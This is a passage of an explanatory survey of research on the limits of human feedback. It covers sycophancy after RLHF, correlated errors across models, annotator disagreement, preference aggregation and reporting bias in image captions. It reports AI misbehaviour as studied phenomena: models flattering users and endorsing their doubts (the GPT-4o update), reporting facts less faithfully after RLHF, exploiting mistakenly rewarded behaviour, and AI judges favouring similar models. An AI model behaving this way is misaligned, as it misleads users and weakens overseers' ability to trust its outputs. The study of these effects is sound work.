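Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, also found that larger models were more sycophantic, in this case among Google's PaLM models. They then trained models briefly on artificial examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion, which made the models less likely to repeat the user's view.

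Changing the training signal can quickly change a model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in standard tests and a trial with users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

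For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI instead trained against sycophancy by scoring responses for it and using those scores as a reward signal. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. The two models differed in other ways too, so the new reward may not account for the whole drop.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF, so its size stayed the same. The researchers gave the model information that was positive, negative or inconclusive, and measured how closely its claims followed that information. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the association fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after RLHF. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that the fall came more from a weaker tendency to report the facts than from a weaker ability to identify them.

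If the model still has the knowledge, a better training signal can bring it out. But larger models may also get better at finding whatever raters mistakenly reward, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites some evidence of this. The report also says that human feedback has greatly reduced other problems, such as offensive output.

### Different models with the same mistakes

If different models learn mistakes from the same human material, they should make the same mistakes. Models do make the same mistakes as each other, and do so more often as they become more capable, though shared human data is only one possible reason.

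Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this in 130 language models. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for this:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

The expected agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. For two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, it is about 81%. If they actually agree on 87% of questions, their similarity is about 0.3. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

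*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a benchmark with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13%.

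On the first benchmark, agreement between two models was only 2.2 percentage points higher when they had the same developer, but about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second benchmark, sharing a developer or an architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy.

Wrong answer keys could produce part of this trend. Suppose 3% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, and two models both give the true answer to those questions. Suppose also that when both models really miss a question, each picks one of the three wrong options at random. If two weak models miss the same further 30% of the questions, they will give the same answer on 39% of the questions marked wrong for both. If two strong models miss the same further 3%, the figure is 67%. Faulty keys are rare in some subjects, but their share of the remaining errors grows as models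 improve. Stronger models may also rule out the implausible options and be left with the same tempting one.

Other measurements have similar complications. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, searched for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on one small model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But the errors of two perfect forecasters with the same information would have a correlation of 1, because both would give the same forecasts and miss the same unexpected outcomes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 among the best models' deviations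 on 62 tasks, and it was still 0.84 after adjusting for question difficulty.

Researchers have not yet established how much of the similarity between models' mistakes comes from shared human data. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend towards similarity in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that similar feedback makes models alike. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and changing the architecture did not seem to be enough to make models' errors diverge. They also cite earlier work in which image models trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. *Three Ceilings* (2026) describes an audit by Kuai and colleagues that traced similar behaviour to common pretraining text, training on other models' output, and similar alignment methods. Only some of these involve human errors. Separating human errors from the rest would require training similar models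 on text and feedback from different people, then checking whether each model repeats the mistakes of the people it learned from.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) comes closer to testing a specific bias. It compares the errors that four families of models made about the features of writing systems, and attributes their common errors to web text, which it says is the only thing the families share. But they may also have been trained with similar feedback.

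Shared errors limit how well one model can check another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

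Adding judges does little to reduce shared error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine frontier models provides only about as much information as two independent votes. In the formula for averaging annotators, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.3 independent votes.

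Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether it helps to pair models from different families. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce that share to 4.2%.

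They got similar results when they read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models got wrong fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both got wrong rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

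## Disagreement about what is better

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer response B. The best prediction of the next person's choice is A, which is right 70% of the time. A larger model can't do better unless it has information about who is choosing. But perhaps nobody has made a mistake. In the grading job, graders could reasonably differ over whether to pass an incomplete answer. The 30% counts as error only if there is a target that the minority missed.

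### How often people disagree

Most preference datasets publish one combined label per pair, which hides any disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two of these datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. On 39% of the pairs, they disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, the figure was 24%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

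Agreement rates vary with the annotators and the prompts. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs, but its three annotators were all doctoral students with an interest in computer science. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments per pair on open-ended requests and found that people were often close to evenly split. Training annotators doesn't remove the problem, since those who worked on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) still repeatedly found pairs where they couldn't confidently choose one response over the other.

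People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. This would happen if each person picked their usual favorite 80% of the time, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two people with identical tastes and the same inconsistency would also agree only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but it shows that low agreement between people does not by itself prove that their tastes differ. Some of the disagreement may be random error, which more data can average out.

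Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. The most common cause was length, which contributed to 38% of the cases from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, for example, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53. Formatting and unclear requests each contributed to between 20% and 32% of cases. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. The researchers inferred these causes from the text and agreed only moderately on how to classify them. Even so, the results suggest that most disagreement is not careless labelling.

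### How pooled comparisons can pick the worse response

Disagreement becomes a problem for training when developers pool everyone's choices into one reward model. Suppose there are two responses and two groups of users, who value the responses on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of users | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If everyone chooses the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model then scores A about 0.4 points higher, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards A, even though B has nearly twice the average value. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of 60% more precise.

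A better analysis of the same choices would not help. If the 40% valued B at 0.05 instead of 1, they would still choose it every time, but B's average value would be 0.32 and A would be the better response. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so they can't show how much the 40% value B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that no method can always rank responses by their average value from such choices, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

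They also prove that with enough data, standard preference learning with a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, named after an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other responses, so the ranking depends on which other responses are included. Suppose raters also see a response C, which the 60% rank last and the 40% rank between B and A. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model now ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Adding C corrects the ranking if the 40% value B at 1, but makes it wrong if they value B at 0.05.

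Pooling people's choices ranks responses by average value when individuals differ from the average randomly and in the same pattern for every response. It can fail when a response matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority and seriously harms the students who need it.

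### How large the loss can be

In the worked case, people always choose the response they value more. Real choices are less consistent, which can help here because people waver more between responses they value almost equally. If the 60% waver between A and B while the 40% always choose B, A wins overall only if the 60% choose it more than five times in six. Otherwise, B wins and the pooled comparisons give the right answer.

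Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value can be lost when choices are noisy in this way. They assume that each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry formula of their own, with a number $\beta$ that sets how reliably people choose what they value more. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. If each person supplies one comparison, then no method can guarantee a distortion below

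$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses, even with infinitely many comparisons. If people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 73% of the time, $\beta$ is 1 and the bound is 1.08. If they do so more than 99% of the time, $\beta$ is 5 and the bound is 2.5. The more reliably people choose, the less their choices reveal about how strongly they feel.

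The proof constructs a population in which comparisons cannot identify the best response. With $\beta = 5$, suppose that about 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so every comparison comes out 50–50, even though the special response has an average value of 0.025, two and a half times that of any other.

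Distortion is a ratio, and in this example the absolute loss is only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion also describes the worst case, so it doesn't measure how much value real users lose.

Some of the loss from disagreement also comes from the training method, so developers can reduce it without collecting different data. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote, and it achieves the lowest possible distortion. For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high. When the usual penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

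### Fifteen million votes from a forum

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how preference models respond to scale among the studies discussed here. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The two answers in each pair responded to the same question but had received different numbers of votes. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once.

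They measured the loss on three kinds of test. The first contains planted flaws, such as a factual error or a well-written answer to the wrong question. The second contains problems with known answers in mathematics, coding, science and following instructions. The third is subjective and uses choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare anonymous models), trained annotators' ratings from HelpSteer2, and judgments by GPT-4. The table shows how the loss changed as training data increased.

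| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Known answers | No general improvement | Fell slightly on two tests, rose on some harder ones | Fell on all six tests |
| Subjective choices | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

On the known-answer tests, as on the safety probes, testing only the smaller models would have been misleading about what scaling can do. But on the subjective tests, the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

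Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. People often vote for longer answers, and their models learned this shortcut first. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose steadily. More data and larger models reduced this bias, but the models' predictions were still more strongly linked to length than the votes were.

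A model that relies less on length will do worse on a test whose judges like long answers. To check for this, the researchers adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold text and compared the models again. The 72-billion-parameter model now beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the subjective tests, except on GPT-4's judgments, where it was slightly behind. So style had hidden some of the benefit of model size.

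But style explains only part of the result. The adjustment barely changed the scores on HelpSteer2, where the loss also had not fallen. Even after the adjustment, more training data did not improve the results on the subjective tests. General overconfidence can't explain this either, because the adjustment also rescaled the models' scores.

A broader explanation is that Stack Exchange voters and the test judges want different things. If so, learning the voters' preferences more precisely would eventually stop helping to predict the judges' choices. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when their 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 responses and an AI judge scored its picks. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose instructions call for concise answers, scores improved until the model had trained on about 10 million comparisons. On Alpaca Eval, whose instructions call only for the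 best answer from a human point of view, scores peaked at 0.6 million.

Further training on the right kind of data also helped. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons predicted 64.8% of the Chatbot Arena choices after adjustment for style, and 66.7% if it had been trained on the forum votes first. With a larger set of 800,000 comparisons, it predicted 68.1% without the forum training and 68.9% with it. The model had therefore learned something useful about subjective preferences from the forum votes, even though the direct tests showed no trend.

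We can't tell how much room for improvement is left, because only one Chatbot Arena user judged each pair. If users would often disagree about the same pair, 69% may be close to the best possible. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective preferences depends more on better annotation than on more data of this kind. Their results support this for forum votes, but 15 million comparisons are few by pretraining standards, and a single source of votes can't represent every human signal.

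### Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5

If some errors come from ambiguity in the task, a better model should still make them, while making fewer errors of its own. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* on four tasks from education research, including rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said and rating the grammar of sentences by language learners. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four. The researchers estimated that nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in errors specific to the model, while errors caused by the task changed by less than 1%.

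That stability comes partly from the formula. Xu and colleagues asked two graduate students to do the same tasks and compared their labels with the dataset's official ones. If people make a certain kind of error at rate $h$ and the model makes it at rate $m$, the formula assigns this much of the model's error to the task:

$$\frac{h}{h+m}\times m$$

Suppose people are wrong 10% of the time and a new model lowers the error rate from 40% to 30%. The formula puts the task's share at 8% before and 7.5% after. Almost all of the improvement would be attributed to the model, regardless of which errors disappeared, because the formula doesn't account for whether people and the model were wrong about the same items. The main human error rates also came from only 20 items per task, so a single label makes a large difference.

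Another result from the study suggests that developers can reduce some of this ambiguity. On the task about teachers' replies, people mostly confused neighbouring ratings. Using 200 more labelled examples to improve the model's instructions made the model substantially more accurate. The examples may have shown where the dataset's creators drew the line between neighbouring ratings, which the written instructions had left unclear.

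### Adding information about who is choosing

Developers often train reward models on the majority choice for each pair of responses, so a 60–40 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting models strongly favored one response even when people were divided. Training on every individual judgment did not solve this, but they had more success with a model that predicts a range of scores for each response. In tests on MultiPref that compared a divided pair with a pair on which people agreed, such a model rated the divided pair as more divisive 62% of the time, up from 46% (slightly worse than chance), with no loss of accuracy in predicting choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes a similar approach, using datasets with several judgments per pair.

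Siththaranjan and colleagues used predicted ranges to score responses more cautiously. Some people had compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the training data did not show which comparisons were which. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. A model that scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range did so 13% of the time, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

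A range can show a developer that people disagree, but not what a particular user wants. In the worked case, the average value is 0.70 if everyone gets B, and 0.76 if the 60% get A and the 40% get B. To do the latter, the developer needs to know only which group each user belongs to, not how strongly anyone feels.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that uses group membership in this way, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and knowledge of coffee. The method learned from one simulated comparison per person. For the group each method served worst, distortion was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning applied to everyone together, and 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random, so the pooled method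 did worse than chance. If group membership is unrelated to what people like, though, the worst-case bound is as high as before.

Collecting several comparisons from each person can also help, because the pattern of their choices may reveal what kind of user they are. Gölz and colleagues note that their lower bound then no longer applies to all methods, though it still applies to RLHF and Nash learning.

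It would be cheaper to let a language model guess what each person would choose, but different models can give different guesses. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, described travelers to nine models and asked how likely each traveler was to choose each of 300 US airports. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters gave the same five most likely destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. The study did not compare the answers with real travelers' choices, so the largest model may still be the most accurate. But each model gave stable answers when asked repeatedly, even though the models disagreed with each other, so consistent answers don't prove that a model has learned what people want.

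Another approach is to ask people a more precise question. In *CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a company's report on its own method, five people judged 500 model outputs. They agreed 63% of the time on whether an output was good medical advice, and 85% of the time on whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged reasons not to take them. But the second question is also narrower, and advice can meet both conditions and still be bad. Ball also states that disagreement over preferences stays at 30–50% regardless of compute, but supports this with disagreement rates from earlier work, not a test at different scales.

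### When no single target exists

All these remedies assume there is a right answer to recover, but some questions may not have one. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other lists some. People who agree on every fact may still prefer different responses because they want different things from an assistant.

Even the average value in the worked case depends on a debatable choice. Averaging treats a value of 1 for one person as equal to a value of 1 for another, and lets a minority with strong feelings outweigh a majority with mild ones. That seems right for the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Asking for ratings instead of choices would reveal more about how strongly people feel, but people may use a scale differently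 or exaggerate to get their way.

Until someone decides how to weigh people's preferences, a model's excess error on such a question is undefined, because there is no target to measure it against. The decision also determines whether more data can help. In the worked case, a few hundred comparisons are enough to train a correct reward model if the target is the response that most users prefer. If the target is the response with the higher average value, the same model is wrong, and no number of comparisons will correct it.

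## What words and labels leave out

Divided votes show when people disagree, but missing information may leave no trace in the labels. For example, people will usually caption a photograph of a cat to the left of a dog with something like "a cat and a dog", and will write the same if the animals swap places. Both captions are correct, and everyone may agree on them. But a model that learns only from such captions can't learn which arrangement people call "left", even though the pictures it trains on show the difference.

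Many different situations get the same caption, label or rating, which loses the details that distinguish them. Scaling can make up for this if people sometimes include those details, but not if they always leave them out. If one caption in a thousand mentions which side of the image a cat is on, a million captions contain a thousand examples, and a larger dataset contains more. Adding captions doesn't add any examples if none of them mention the cat's position.

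### Hard and soft labels

A *hard label* names a single class, such as "dog". A *soft label* gives a probability for each class, such as 90% dog and 10% cat. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the two by counting the comparisons each implies. With ten classes, the hard label "dog" implies that the picture is closer to a typical dog than to a typical member of any other class, which makes 9 comparisons. A soft label with ten different probabilities ranks all ten classes, which makes 45. With 1,000 classes, the numbers are 999 and 499,500.

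Labels also imply comparisons between pictures, such as which of two looks more like a dog. For $n$ pictures and $k$ classes, the totals are

$$T_{\text{hard}} = n(k-1) + n^2\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) \qquad T_{\text{soft}} = \frac{kn(k+n-2)}{2}$$

Soft labels imply 500 times as many comparisons as hard labels when a dataset has one picture in each of 1,000 classes, but only five or six times as many when it has ten classes, regardless of how many pictures it contains. Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that cheap hard labels are a reasonable choice for large datasets with few classes, and that soft labels are more useful when there are many classes or few examples. These counts somewhat overstate the advantage of soft labels, because many of the comparisons follow from others.

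Combining enough hard labels can also produce a soft label. In one of the experiments, about 50 people each chose a single class for every picture in a set of 10,000. If 45 of them choose "dog" and 5 choose "cat", the labels together show that the picture resembles both, which no single label can show. This works only because people's choices vary. If everyone always picked the most likely class, every label would be "dog", and collecting more labels would not reveal the resemblance to a cat.

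The benefits in training were modest. With 80 pictures per class, image classifiers had a loss of 1.80 after training on hard labels and 1.67 after training on the averaged choices. But the researchers got about two-thirds of that improvement, a loss of 1.71, by softening every hard label by the same amount, which required no extra information from people. The averaged choices had a clearer advantage on test pictures that differed from the training pictures.

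*Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) shows that turning a hard label into a good soft one requires additional information only about the classes the annotator did not choose, so collecting a full set of probabilities may not be necessary.

### How much a prompt determines

A prompt can leave things out too. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a limit from this. $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ is a reference answer. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. The *reliability ceiling* is their ratio:

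$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

By the data-processing inequality, a model's output cannot contain more information about the reference answer than the prompt does, however large the model is. Majumdar splits the shortfall into two parts:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

The resolvable gap $\delta_r$ comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, such as a company's codebase. Retrieving documents, adding examples or using tools can close it. These methods can't close the subjective gap $\delta_u$, which comes from matters that have no settled answer, such as taste.

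Suppose people ask an assistant for birthday messages. A message can be in English or French, formal or casual, and a joke or a poem. If the eight types are equally common, $H(Y)$ is 3 bits. The language of the request determines the language of the message, which is 1 bit. The recipient would determine the formality, but the prompt doesn't mention the recipient, so another bit is resolvable. The last bit is subjective, because the user has no settled view about jokes and poems. $R^*$ is therefore 1/3, and each gap is also 1/3. If the user adds that the message is for their boss, $R^*$ rises to 2/3. Training a larger model on more messages would not change either value of $R^*$.

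The ceiling is a share of information, not a success rate. In this example, the best possible model matches the reference message's type 25% of the time before the user mentions the boss and 50% afterwards.

It is also a poor measure of quality when many answers are acceptable. If the user would be equally happy with a joke or a poem, a model that has information about the boss can succeed every time, although $R^*$ is still 2/3. If one message would please everyone, a model could satisfy every user by always returning it, but its output would contain no information about the reference. Conversely, a model that always swapped English and French would get full credit for the language, because a consistent swap loses no information, as with swapped boxes on a grading form.

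Majumdar allows for this in part. Two programs with different variable names can pass the same tests, so for code the ceiling should apply to what a program does, not to its exact text. Majumdar also proves a bound on failure that takes acceptable alternatives into account:

$$P(\text{failure}) \ \ge\ \frac{H(Y) - \log_2(2N)}{B} - R^*$$

$N$ is the largest number of reference answers that one output can satisfy, and $B$ is the number of bits needed to specify an output. For the original birthday request, $B$ is 3. If only the exact type is acceptable, $N$ is 1 and the model must fail at least a third of the time. If jokes and poems are interchangeable, $N$ is 2 and the lower bound on the failure rate falls to zero.

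As evidence, Majumdar compares the best scores on public benchmarks. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models have similar scores well below the maximum, whereas on maths benchmarks their scores are similar only near the maximum. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if the scoring methods for writing could not measure further improvement.

Where the ceiling applies, it limits the best possible model too, so it doesn't create excess error. It also doesn't cover everything a model fails to know. Majumdar includes missing world knowledge in the resolvable gap, but "What is the capital of Australia?" has one fixed answer, so $R^*$ is 1 whether or not a model knows it. More training text can teach the model that answer. The ceiling falls below 1 only when the same prompt can have different correct answers, as "What is the weather like?" does.

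### What people leave out of captions

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers normally give as much information as the occasion requires and no more. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image captions. People writing captions leave out what seems obvious or irrelevant, a habit called *reporting bias*. Few people count six cats when "a group of cats" will do, and nobody mentions that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots. A caption for a picture of a boy throwing a ball rarely adds that the ball will fall.

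To measure it, they searched LAION-2B, about two billion captions from the web, for words about position, number, negation and time. They then checked 100 matches of each type by hand, since a search for "right of" also finds "right of way". They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions express a spatial relation, 0.1% express negation, 0.2% express time and 1.7% express counting. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

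In the next tests, models choose the correct description of a picture. The options in the spatial test are "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". In the time test, models choose whether the picture shows the moment before or after an event. In the negation test, each option describes an object as not having some attribute, and only one option is true. People answer almost every question correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

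| Model | Counting | Spatial | Time | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (small) | 43.4 | 30.6 | 58.5 | 11.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (large) | 60.0 | 26.0 | 59.0 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 47.3 | 37.6 | 72.5 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 74.5 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 84.6 | 47.1 | 67.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.8 | 98.3 | 84.0 | 56.1 |
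| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 91.5 | 95.0 | 22.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | 88.2 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 64.7 |

OpenCLIP models learn from LAION by matching pictures with their captions. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 of them, which varied in number of parameters, number of captions (80 million to 2 billion), and number of training examples seen (up to 34 billion). Scores on the spatial and time tests stayed near chance at every size, while counting improved with scale. The error rate on negation stayed near 87%, which is worse than guessing. A model that ignores the word "not" will choose an attribute it can see in the picture, which is always the wrong answer.

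The pattern fits reporting bias, because the only skill that clearly improved is also the one captions mention most. But the counting test is weaker evidence than the others, since its pictures originally came from LAION.

Missing information probably doesn't fully explain the failures. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is two million, far more than a person needs to learn the word "left". The training method may keep OpenCLIP models from making good use of those captions. To match "a cat left of a dog" with the right picture, a model only has to find the picture with a cat and a dog, unless the same batch also contains a picture with the animals reversed. Other researchers have blamed this kind of training for the failures. Comparing the 32 models can't show which explanation is right, because they all share the same caption source and training method.

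Kamath and colleagues conclude that reaching human performance through scale alone would take an impractical amount of data or parameters. This conclusion depends on extending fitted curves far beyond the models they tested, and it applies only to these captions and this training method. When LLaVA-1.5 grew from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, its spatial score rose from 37.6 to 61.7, although its negation score fell. About 4.7% of LLaVA-1.5's training text expresses spatial relations, nearly fifty times the share in LAION. Scale may work better when the training signal includes the relevant detail more often.

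Adding captions translated from other languages did not raise the scores, as it should have if English speakers left out details that others include. A small OpenCLIP model trained with translated captions scored 27.4 on the spatial test, compared with 30.6 for the English-only model. Kamath and colleagues infer that speakers of all languages omit the same things, but this comparison involves a single small model. That model also scored lower on counting, at 23.3 compared with 43.4, which suggests that the two models differed in other ways.

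The strongest counter-evidence in the study comes from Qwen2-VL. With 7 billion parameters, it scored 98.3 on the spatial test, 51 points more than the earlier Qwen-VL model of about the same size. So models of this size can learn spatial relations, and ordinary web captions don't necessarily prevent it. The full training data is not public, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came from more data, better captions or training aimed at such tasks. Negation remained hard even for the best models. The newest models in the study date from 2024, when several had already almost solved the spatial test, so the results can't show how well 2026 models handle these tasks.

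### Asking for what is missing

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three came from existing datasets. The fourth, which the researchers wrote, asked explicitly for all four types of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each type.

| Instructions | Counting | Spatial | Time | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
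| COCO | 23 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| PixMo | 43 | 21 | 1 | 12 |
| New instructions | 39 | 14 | 44 | 52 |

When people were asked to mention negation, the number of captions that did so rose from 2 to 52. For time, it rose from 2 to 44. People could already describe these things but had seen no reason to. However, asking for one type of information did little to increase the others, and requiring longer captions mostly produced more of what people already mentioned. Developers therefore have to know which information is missing before they can ask for it.

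Using a language model to write the captions can introduce new errors. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, following instructions to mention numbers and positions, and some of its descriptions confused left with right.

A small training experiment suggests that better captions would help. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 13B on another 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in the captions written under their new instructions. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4. When only about 7% of the 26,000 examples involved counting, it rose to 50.7. The counting examples came from an existing dataset, so the experiment did not test captions written under the new instructions. The higher score is also still far below human performance.

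### Bits per second and bits in a corpus

Some researchers argue more broadly that language is too narrow a channel to convey what people know about the world. Speech does convey information slowly. Christophe Coupé and colleagues studied 17 languages in 2019 and found that languages with more information per syllable tend to be spoken more slowly. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* gives figures of 5 to 8 bits per syllable and about 39 bits per second in every language.

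Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the true rate is lower, because the 39 bits include much that a listener could predict from context. An expert typist produces about ten characters per second, and each character of English carries only about one bit for a reader who has seen the preceding text, which gives about 10 bits per second. They find similar rates for memorizing playing cards and playing Tetris. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

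These figures measure different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the behavioural rate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. The figure for the eye measures its capacity for any visual detail, whether or not that detail is useful.

Each person writes slowly, but the text many people produce can still contain a lot of information. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with a loss of about 1.97 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token, so its training text contained roughly 4 trillion bits. One person typing continuously at 10 bits per second would need nearly 13,000 years to produce that much. A model learns from many writers, so the speed of any one of them doesn't limit how much it can learn.

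In 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared totals instead. A four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second, the child has received about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes. That is roughly 50 times the $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text used to train a large language model at the time. LeCun's figure for the optic nerves is close to Zheng and Meister's estimate of at most about 100 million bits per second for each eye.

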